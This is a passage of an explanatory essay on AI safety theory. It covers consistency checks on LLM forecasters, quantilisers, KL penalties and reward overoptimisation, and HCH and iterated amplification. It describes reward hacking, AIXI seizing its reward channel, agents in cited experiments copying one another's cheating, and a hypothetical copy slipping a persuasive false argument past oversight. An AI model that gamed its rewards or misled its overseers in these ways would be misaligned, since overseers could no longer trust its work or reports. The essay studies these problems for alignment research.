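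OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the check on opposites in 58% of the website sets and 52% of the news sets. It also failed the rewording check more than half the time. These figures are too old to describe current models.

The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy, using questions whose answers were already known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of the predictions. The check on conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For all the checks together, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. The check on opposites was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the overall relationship arises because better models do better on most tests, and the number of forecasters was small. Still, errors on a general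 knowledge test correlated with forecasting error at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check appears to measure something more specific than general ability.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, treated its answers as market prices, and replaced them with the prices an arbitrage trader would move them to. The new answers did better on the kinds of consistency check used to correct them, but not reliably on other checks or when scored against the actual outcomes. This is unsurprising, because a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, even though its answers give no information about the outcomes.

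Paleka and colleagues' work seems to have arisen separately from logical induction. They credit the idea of consistency checks to a 2023 paper by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, they take their pricing rule from the economist Robin Hanson's work on prediction markets, and they don't cite Garrabrant's work. The two projects are similar because both start from the old argument about Dutch books. An important difference is that traders in logical induction can profit from proved results as well as from inconsistencies, so a reasoner that answered 50% to everything would soon lose money.

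In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested an experiment that would take a narrow subject and a set of very simple traders, find roughly stable prices by standard approximation methods, and test whether the result learns to respect logical patterns. The corrected forecaster comes fairly close to this, and its failure to improve on other checks is mildly discouraging. But it used only three kinds of check and had no traders that learned from outcomes, so it isn't a fair test.

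### Guarantees without a deadline

Critics of logical induction can cite the theorem that a logical inductor remains one even if someone replaces its prices with nonsense on any finite number of days. A system could therefore meet the criterion and be wrong about everything for its first trillion days. Nobody could ever establish from a system's behaviour whether it meets the criterion.

The particular algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built is slightly better than this, because its construction limits each trader's winnings at every moment. The combined trader gains less than $1 and loses at most $2 on the other traders, so trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars can never be more than

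3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars

ahead. For the 20th trader on the list, with a budget of $1, that is about $6.3 million. If the trader made 5 cents a day from badly priced digits of π, the limit would allow the mistake to continue for about 126 million days. For the 100th trader, the limit is over 10³⁰ dollars. Solomonoff's error bound is much more useful because it grows only with the logarithm of 1/weight.

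Andrew Critch, one of the five people who developed logical induction, later co-wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which identifies two gaps in the theory. Logical induction provides no upper limit on what a reasoner with a given amount of computing power can do, and no usable estimate of how much computing a task will need. A theory that filled these gaps could make some machine-learning experiments unnecessary by predicting their results.

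Oesterheld and colleagues reply that some of this is too much to ask, because no theory could specify the best use of ten hours on a particular computer for any problem, or the right odds for a bet on a particular conjecture. This explains why a theory that covers every efficient hypothesis can offer only long-run guarantees. The same reason doesn't apply to every theory, since learning theorists do prove explicit limits on error after a given number of rounds for methods that draw on a finite list of advisers.

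A better defence is that the criterion clarifies what to expect from a reasoner with limited time. Earlier theorists had listed desirable properties, some of which turned out to be incompatible. Logical induction replaces much of that list with one requirement, that nobody with modest computing power should be able to find a pattern in the reasoner's mistakes and keep profiting from it. The reasoner may be unsure about a distant digit of π, but it shouldn't keep giving 15% to something that happens 10% of the time. This is an advance in understanding, and Oesterheld and colleagues built on it. But the people who test language models reached a workable measure of inconsistency without logical induction, so it doesn't yet count as a concept that practitioners needed.

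Soares, another of the five, had told Dewey in 2017 that a theory of this kind should help AI developers. Nine years later, supporters of logical induction were still proposing uses for it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, suggests it for agents that can read each other's code. Such an agent may not have time to prove that another program will cooperate, and the prices would give it a degree of confidence in the meantime. The Alignment Research Center has worked on the related problem of estimating a neural network's behavior when a full proof isn't feasible. An agent that has to decide now whether to trust another program would also need to know how accurate the current price is, and the theory does not yet provide a way to find out.

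## Quantilisers and limits on optimisation in language-model training

AIXI seizes its reward channel because it always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent that optimises less hard, called a quantiliser. It starts from a base distribution that its designers trust, such as the probabilities of the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

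MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. An agent that maximises its profit might crash the market along the way, because its score doesn't penalise a crash. A quantiliser is less likely to do this if few human traders would.

### The bound on harm

Picking at random from the top fraction *q* multiplies the probability of each action in that fraction by 1/*q* and rules out all the others. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So if *p*(*a*) is the base probability of action *a*, and *c*(*a*) is the harm it does, which can be zero but not negative, then

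expected harm ≤ Σ *c*(*a*) × *p*(*a*)/*q* = (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 human trading plans would crash the market, and count a crash as a harm of 1. The expected harm under the base distribution is 0.001, so a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if every plan that would cause a crash is in the top 1%. A maximiser has no such limit, because it would always choose the highest-scoring plan, even if that plan would crash the market. The quantiliser's bound holds even if its designers don't know which plans are harmful.

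Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same protection achieves a higher expected score. If a rule made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely, the bound would fail whenever all the harm came from that action. Every rule with this protection must therefore stay within this limit, and the highest-scoring one gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) describes imitation and maximisation as the two extremes of quantilisation. With *q* = 1 the agent copies the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser and the guarantee disappears. As Taylor acknowledged, the guarantee is also of little use when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad consequences. The harms and benefits might cancel out under the base distribution, but a quantiliser could multiply the harms without keeping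 the benefits.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilisation to agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. Suppose that 1% of states are corrupt and that at least 10% show a reward of 0.9 or more. A quantiliser that picks one of those high-reward states at random and stays there has at most a 10% chance of choosing a corrupt one, so its true reward averages at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A maximiser might instead choose a corrupt state that shows a perfect reward.

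### Best-of-*n* sampling and the KL penalty

Developers can get a similar guarantee from best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model generates *n* answers and a reward model selects the highest-scoring one. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommended it as a simpler method that is almost as good. An answer can be selected only if it is among the *n* samples, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its chance of appearing in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100, like a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01. If 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful and the reward model always scores harmful answers highest, the chance of a harmful result is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

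Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and developers usually limit the change with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. If the original model gives an answer *x* the probability *Q*(*x*) and the new model gives it *P*(*x*), then

KL = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

Training maximises expected reward minus β × KL, where KL is the divergence from the original model, measured in nats, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this is equivalent to updating a belief, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reward model overrates one answer by 9.2β, that answer becomes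 about 10,000 times as likely, relative to the others, as it would be with the correct score.

The penalty doesn't stop a rare event from becoming much more common. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred costs only

0.01 × ln(10,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats,

because the large ratio enters as a logarithm and counts only 1% of the time. Using the formula KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, best-of-two sampling comes to 0.19 nats, more than twice as much, yet it can't do more than double the probability of anything.

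### Experiments on overoptimisation

The early experiments measured average quality rather than rare disasters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

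The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √KL

and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the strength of the penalty). On this curve the score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve and used far more KL for the same improvement, so they concluded that KL is a poor way to compare methods. Adding a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any given KL, the gold score was no better than without the penalty, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

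Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) started from theory instead of curve-fitting, deriving an upper limit on performance that depends on the KL and the amount of preference data. They also proved that a method can reach this limit. The resulting law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. This is a good example of theory that makes measurable predictions, but the experiments relied on a gold model, which can't reproduce the mistakes human judges make.

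### Rare answers with enormous scores

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty can fail completely. They wrote the score as true quality plus an error and found that whether the penalty fails depends on how common very large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a threshold *t* falls more slowly than exponentially as *t* grows.

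Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.15 nats. Errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers, and a policy that produces them once in 100,000 answers also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. Almost all the answers are the same as before, so their true quality barely changes.

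Kwa and colleagues proved a similar result for sampling from the original model and keeping only answers that score above a threshold, which is what a quantiliser does. If the errors are heavy-tailed, independent of quality and much more prone to extremes than quality, raising the threshold eventually produces answers no better than the original model's average. Taylor's bound limits a quantiliser's harm but doesn't guarantee any benefit.

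If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. It is not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. For example, a reward model might score excellent and terrible answers perfectly but make large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores may then go mostly to overrated mediocre answers.

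Tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy tails. One search for high-scoring text found an answer so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. Gao and colleagues had still seen quality fall, which Kwa and colleagues thought was probably because the reward model's errors depend on quality. Heavy tails are therefore a danger in theory but probably did not cause the failures researchers had already observed. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, rules out the failure that heavy tails would cause, though models can still game the test.

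### A penalty with a guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, look for a penalty that guarantees an improvement in true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, *r*, over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

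Their penalty uses χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which squares the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of taking its logarithm. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the guarantee is

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*.

If *r* = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the policy has to move to χ² = 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

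The following table shows, for each of the three kinds of limit, how often a policy could produce an outcome that the base policy produces once in a million, if it moves no further from the base policy than a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 can.

| Limit | Highest possible frequency |
|---|---|
| No outcome more than 100 times as likely | 1 in 10,000 |
| χ² divergence of at most 99 | 1 in 100 |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38 in 100 |

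Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in each one. A car that turns slightly too far at one bend takes almost the same actions as a safe driver but may end up off the road. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. Penalising changes in the situations reached gave a better true reward than the usual penalty in all four, and χ² often did better than KL. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework with robust optimisation, which plans for the worst case that the known facts allow.

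This comes close to a guarantee with testable conditions. Developers can estimate *r* by asking people to rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour, if they can judge it. But a sample of 10,000 will probably miss a disaster that occurs once in a million runs. If that disaster is bad enough to dominate the true reward, the estimate of *r* could be very wrong.

### Imitating people in new situations

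Another problem arises when the base policy is a model of people the developers trust, rather than those people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, using an ideal imitator that applies Solomonoff induction to the record of those people's actions.

For each program the imitator considers, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit the record equally well, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. The second is longer only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good plan. If this takes 50 bits, the imitator gives at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of its probability to near-maximal reward-seeking after the event. A policy that always behaves this way after the event has a total KL divergence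 from the imitator of at most 50 bits, or about 35 nats, over the rest of its lifetime. More training data helps only when it includes simple events that had never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues proved that these run out extremely slowly.

If the imitator gave this behaviour a probability of exactly 2⁻⁵⁰, a quantiliser that chose among whole lifetimes with *q* = 0.01 would select it at most about once in 11 trillion tries. A policy limited to the same KL as that quantiliser, 4.6 nats, could do it about 14% of the time. So the weakness comes partly from the imitator and partly from using KL. A limit on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, would be worse. With a limit of 1%, a policy could take a disastrous action almost 1% of the time even if the base policy never took it.

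Cohen and colleagues then trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher talking to a student. The reward was another model's score of how positive the student's replies sounded. They capped KL for the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, it moved some way towards silence. Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubted that a teacher would keep ignoring the student in even that share of real conversations. A language-model judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

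In longer conversations with the same total KL limit, silence was at least as common. Developers who watch the average KL per token (a word or piece of a word) could therefore miss the problem, because switching to a simple bad habit raises the total KL once and continuing it adds little. This useful practical lesson came from the theory. However, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment confirmed only part of the argument. The teacher's silence was simple, but not because it maximised reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

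As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the record gives it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help the rest of the time. With high probability, it never makes an action more likely than the trusted people would. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and they warn that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves.

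### Finding a safe base distribution

A bound of 100 times the base risk is useful only if the base risk is very small. To be 95% confident that a model gives harmful answers less than once in a million tries, a developer would need about 3 million samples with no harmful ones, and someone would have to check each one correctly for harm. Developers also want systems to do things people rarely manage. If a person would find a working plan once in a billion tries, *q* has to be about one in a billion, and the bound is useful only if harmful plans are much rarer than that.

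A common worry is that an agent with modest goals might build a maximiser to achieve them. MIRI answered that a quantiliser would avoid this if building a maximiser were very unlikely under the base distribution. That defence is weaker now that people routinely hand work to AI agents, because this habit can make such actions more likely under the base distribution.

### Many actions in a row

The risk of harm can also build up over repeated choices. If each choice carries a 10% risk, which the bound allows with a base risk of 0.1% and *q* = 0.01, then ten independent choices carry a 65% risk. The risk can grow much faster when harm comes from a combination of actions. A language model that quantilised each token separately with *q* = 0.5 could make a particular 100-token answer up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely as under the base model.

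Best-of-*n* avoids this by choosing among complete answers. Doing the same is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't try 100 complete courses of action and undo 99 of them. If a single hundredfold limit were shared equally among 100 actions, each action could become only about 1.05 times as likely, so the agent would do little more than imitate.

Abram Demski found a similar problem in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a proposal in which each round of quantilising selects a system that helps to set up the next round. If the base distribution has a probability *c* of catastrophe, each round can raise it to *c*/*q*, so the overall guarantee gets worse with every round. Demski also suspected that harmful systems might be more common in the base distribution than systems good enough for the task. In that case *c* is greater than *q*, and the bound exceeds 1.

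In a comment, Demski suggested sampling only systems close to the current one and requiring each new system to have, for example, half the previous system's chance of catastrophe. If every system met that requirement, the total risk would never exceed twice the first system's risk. But each system would estimate the risk of its successor, so a single bad estimate could lead to a catastrophe.

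## Dividing a hard question among many human-level reasoners

A quantiliser can't safely go far beyond the people it imitates. Paul Christiano proposed getting more out of the same trusted people by having a system imitate what a person would say after handing parts of the question to many copies of themselves. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, the aim is to let people build AI assistants of any power that can compete with unaligned AI and only try to help their operators.

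### Humans consulting HCH

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first posted in 2016) describes a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he added that it had plenty of problems.

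Suppose Hugh has to choose between two designs for a city's transport network. He asks ten copies about costs, journey times, risks and so on. Each of them asks ten more copies, and each of those asks another ten. That makes

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 consultations.

At 15 minutes each, the consultations take about 278 hours of work. Copies at the same level can work in parallel, so the answer could arrive in about an hour. One more level would raise the total to 11,111 consultations and about 2,778 hours.

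This works only if Hugh has a sensible strategy. If he passes every question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work. One commenter suggested that Hugh should answer any question he can and split up the rest. If he can't prove a theorem but sees that it would follow from three smaller results, he asks a copy to prove each one. The process ends as long as each subquestion is easier than the question it came from.

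If copies of Hugh can consult one another in a loop, the definition of HCH allows more than one set of answers. Another commenter imagined a "universal answer" so persuasive that any Hugh who reads it repeats it. Every copy would then give that answer because the copy it consulted did. Christiano agreed that HCH could have such bad solutions, and said someone would have to rule them out.

The same commenter asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also refer each other to longer texts. He said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

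### What HCH could compute

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* examines how hard a problem HCH and similar schemes could solve if training went perfectly. It assumes that the person can solve every problem in the class P and nothing harder. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The paper also assumes that the trained model is optimal, however much computing that takes, and that the person can consult it. A scheme "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy that makes an optimal model answer correctly.

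A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, proves that HCH can solve every problem in EXP even if the copies exchange only messages short enough for a person to read. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows at most exponentially with the size of the input.

In the proof, the copies work together to run a computer program. If the program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, nobody could write down everything it does, but the number of any single step has at most 31 digits. Hugh can therefore ask what state the program is in at the last step. The copy who gets this question asks others about the step before, looks up the one rule that applies, and reports the result. Other copies work out the contents of single places in the program's memory the same way. The questions stop at step 0, because everyone knows the starting state.

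If the copies can also pass each other pointers to texts of any length, HCH can solve every problem that some program is guaranteed to solve eventually. No one could build the tree in either proof, because a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would need a tree 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep.

Readers disagreed about whether these results matter for real systems. One argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so no trained system will match the ideal, and the ideal being safe doesn't mean the trained system is. Another answered that treating the person as limited to P is only an analogy. People can solve small cases of very hard problems, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is easy by the standards of P. This reader still found the theorems useful, and trusted training algorithms more if they came with a proof of what they would do under ideal conditions.

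That is a fair defence, because a scheme that could not solve hard problems even with perfect training would not be worth developing. But the theorems don't show that ordinary questions can be split up, because the copies in the proof only have to follow rules and need no judgement.

### Programs that nobody understands

The proof also points to a safety problem. The main reason to trust HCH is that it consists of people, who would presumably refuse to help with something terrible. But if the copies only carry out the steps of a program, the answer depends on the program, and each copy sees too little of it to know what it does. To find a good plan, the copies might split up the work of scoring every possible plan and choose the one with the highest score. This search would exploit any flaw in the score, as other maximisers do.

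Some defenders of HCH reply that Hugh can tell his copies not to run arbitrary programs. Such a rule would make the system safer but less capable. At the extreme, an HCH that refused everything except simple arithmetic would be perfectly safe and almost useless. A claim that HCH is aligned therefore means little without a description of what HCH can do.

A copy deep in the tree could also cause trouble without running a program. It might ignore its task and send back a compelling but false argument, presented as something everyone above urgently needs to hear. If this happened once in a million consultations, it would happen about 1,100 times in the ten-level tree. The most persuasive messages would travel furthest, whether or not they were true. Christiano recognised in his essay that a more guarded Hugh is more likely to keep the system faithful to his interests, but also makes it less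 capable.

### Would agent foundations solve the problem?

In 2017 Christiano and Wei Dai argued over how this plan related to MIRI's research in the comments on Dewey's review, *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work*. Christiano said that both approaches have to break thinking into smaller steps. He thought his own version, which he called capability amplification, was formally easier because solving agent foundations would definitely solve capability amplification too, but not the other way round.

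Dai didn't see why. In his view, MIRI wanted to design an agent that could safely use any amount of computing power and rewrite its own code, while Christiano wanted to copy a short-lived human and organise the copies' work. A theory of how an agent can keep clearly defined values as it changes would not obviously help a group of people who don't know what their own values are.

Christiano answered that MIRI's theory would reduce thinking to steps simple enough for transistors, such as making one logical deduction or adjusting the probability of one hypothesis. People can do anything transistors can, so they could follow the same steps. MIRI has to work out every response in advance, which is harder but gives more reason to believe that the steps will preserve alignment. Christiano's approach can leave some responses to the person's judgement, but it also needs a way of dividing questions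 that is efficient enough for people and models to use during training.

Dai was still not convinced. He said that following the theory might mean searching all the options for the one that scores highest on his utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a value. He couldn't do this because he didn't have a utility function.

Christiano's claim holds if solving agent foundations means writing a complete program that pursues its users' goals, because the copies could carry out the program by hand. But MIRI might produce a theory of reasoning that doesn't specify a goal, and Dai was right that this would not tell Hugh what to do. Even with a complete program, the copies would add nothing to it, and it would run much faster on a computer. The claim is about which problem is harder in principle, and is not a reason to solve the harder one first.

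They also disagreed about competition. Dai thought MIRI's work might persuade mainstream researchers to give up designs that nobody understands, whereas under Christiano's approach developers would always have to keep up with rivals free to use any technique, however dangerous. Another commenter thought both approaches might change mainstream AI in this way but were very unlikely to. Christiano said he would prefer his systems to match unaligned ones, but that people should hold the two approaches to the same standard when comparing their difficulty.

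Christiano also defended his plan as concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code for it. He and two colleagues published experiments the following year.

### Iterated amplification

Since no one can actually use 1,111 copies of Hugh, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) replaces the copies with a model. A person breaks a question into subquestions, the model answers each one, and the person uses its answers to write a final answer. Developers then train the model to give that final answer directly. They repeat the process with the improved model, which gives the person better help.

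At first the model answers at random, so the person effectively works alone, and the model learns to copy the person's answers to the easiest questions. The person can then use the model's help with those to answer slightly harder ones. If the model copied perfectly, it would match one consultation after the first round, 11 after the second, 111 after the third and 1,111 after the fourth. The person would still spend only 15 minutes on each training example.

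*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(*M*) for a person answering questions with access to a model *M*. The procedure repeatedly trains *M* to imitate Amp(*M*). Training would be complete when

*M* = Amp(*M*),

which is the definition of HCH with a model in place of the machine. In practice the model is only as good as its training allows. Christiano had already pointed out in his essay that a version of HCH built from a prediction algorithm can't be more capable than the algorithm itself, and that he didn't know whether it would be as capable.

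Iterated amplification resembles the way AlphaZero learned chess and Go. AlphaZero searched ahead to find better moves than its network suggested, then trained the network to suggest those moves. But the rules of the game determined who had won, whereas the only standard in iterated amplification is how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

Mistakes can build up. If each of 1,111 consultations has a 1% chance of going wrong, and any mistake spoils the final answer, then the chance of a correct answer is

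0.99¹¹¹¹ ≈ 0.000014,

or about 1 in 70,000. People can ask for second opinions or notice answers that don't make sense, so the real odds need not be this bad. The calculation shows how much the method depends on catching errors along the way. Whether the model also stays aligned through all these rounds is a separate dispute.

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five puzzles whose answers a computer can check. In one, the model received a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and had to compute where an item would be after up to 63 moves. To find where an item will be after 40 moves, one can ask where it will be after 20, then where an item starting from there will be after another 20. The other puzzles included finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points and working out the value of a variable at the end of a chain of definitions.

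The puzzles started small and grew whenever the model reached 85% accuracy. With iterated amplification, the model learned all five almost as quickly as with ordinary training on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computing per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits up questions, because a second model learned to imitate that procedure and was used in its place most of the time.

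This is a clear success for the method as a training algorithm. But a short program, not a person, split up the questions, and it could look up basic facts about each puzzle without error. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments therefore gave no evidence about whether people can divide up interesting real-world tasks.

### Testing the idea with people

Whether a hard question can be divided among many reasoners doesn't depend on machine learning, so it can be tested with people. If a group can answer the question when each person sees only a small part of it, the question can be divided, whatever kind of model later replaces them. If skilled people fail, better training is unlikely to make that way of dividing it work. Language models in the late 2010s were too weak to handle most of the pieces, so a failure with them would have been hard to interpret.

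Ought, a research nonprofit, called work divided in this way "factored cognition". When Owain Evans introduced a set of Ought's experiments to alignment researchers, he stressed that they involved only human participants. The experiments were meant to show whether iterated amplification, and the related idea of having AI systems debate each other, could work.

Ought (2020) wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was plausible. Ought then combined the judgements to decide whether to accept the claim. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true from false. With one or two levels of supporting argument, the combined judgements beat chance, mainly because participants noticed implausible steps in the arguments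 for false claims.

But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method fragile even for short arguments. Ought called its analysis exploratory and warned that its methods had limitations. The result shows that a group can catch some bad arguments that none of its members has seen in full. Checking an argument already broken into steps is much easier than finding the steps, so the experiment tested only part of what HCH requires. A later reader of Evans's post asked what had become of the research and what that implied for alignment methods of this kind.

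### Can insight be split into short steps?

Physicists spend years learning to think about their subject. The commenter who asked about ten levels of HCH pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe what the people in the tree would do. People can pass on facts and results through notes, but skill is much harder to pass on this way. A scientist may also need to hold a whole hypothesis in mind to see what is wrong with it.

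An informal experiment gave some support to this worry. People worked on problems in ten-minute shifts, each taking over from the last person, and some spent part of their shift tidying the notes they had inherited. One reader concluded that certain problems could not be solved by people working in such short shifts, and wondered whether it would help to have some participants only improve the notes.

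Supporters of HCH can answer that one person who thinks about a problem for a hundred years also breaks it into parts and works on one at a time. This is true, but unlike a new copy of Hugh, that person gets better with practice and remembers what failed.

Christiano and colleagues require only that a person working with several copies of the model do somewhat better than one copy alone, since the next round of training can build on any improvement. The copies can work one after another, and they don't compete for promotion. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite such rivalries. But most of their members have years of training, so their success is weak evidence about people who start with no knowledge of the task.

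This objection is weaker against iterated amplification than against HCH, because the model keeps learning. After enough training, it may solve a problem as a whole, without following the steps people used to teach it. But the person still has only 15 minutes to choose the subquestions and judge the replies. The model may also know things from its training data that no series of questions would bring out. Later theorists started from this difficulty.

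### Summaries of whole novels

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried decomposition on a task that takes people many hours to judge. They trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, the larger with 175 billion parameters, to summarise novels averaging over 100,000 words. The models could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at once.

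A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of about a dozen summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. The researchers trained the model on example summaries that people wrote and on people's choices between pairs of its attempts. These people didn't need to read the book, because they judged each summary only against the text it was directly based on. Each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if they had read whole books.

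For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average the model did much worse than people.

Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries of the individual parts, because errors built up from level to level. Training on the upper levels was difficult, and a model trained only on the opening part of the tree (one group of passages and the summary that combined them) did about as well as models trained on the whole tree.

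Some mistakes came from splitting the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A clue in a detective story may look trivial until the last chapter, by which time the summaries have dropped it. A growing resentment between two characters may appear only in details too small for any chapter summary. Wu and colleagues thought that a learned way of dividing books might help, but not with details scattered this thinly.

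The experiment gave a mixed result as a test of oversight. People who had not read a book could train a model to summarise it, and anyone who doubted a statement in the summary could often trace it down the tree to the original passage. But they had no similar way to find omissions. If the passage summaries left out a murder, a person comparing two summaries near the top of the tree couldn't notice. The researchers could measure such failures only because other people had read the books, and nobody could provide that check for tasks beyond human ability.

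### Division of labour among current models

Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the technical reason for splitting up the novels has largely gone. Developers now use decomposition for bigger jobs. A recursive language model handles a very large body of text by searching it with code and calling copies of itself on selected parts. In a multi-agent research system, a lead model divides a question among several others, which search in parallel, and then combines their reports. Both look like shallow versions of HCH with a model in Hugh's place.

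Their main purpose is to make AI more capable. A model rather than a person usually chooses the subtasks, and users mostly judge the final product. The same is true of some training methods. *RLSR* (2025), on models that learn from rewards they give themselves, cites Christiano and colleagues' paper alongside *LADDER*, a 2025 method in which a model improves itself by recursively breaking problems down. These uses support the assumption that several copies of a model can do better than one, but they don't test whether people could rely on a result that nobody could check as a whole.

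Developers could use the same structure for oversight by having people, or models they trust more, inspect the pieces. The record of who asked what would help them trace errors, as it did with the novels. But each report in that record comes from a model that may have cut corners, and the agents in Vaid's experiments copied one another's cheating. Christiano and colleagues listed the absence of conflicting incentives as an advantage of copies over human employees, but agents trained with ordinary rewards may not have that advantage.

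## Debate between AI systems, from complexity theorem to experiment

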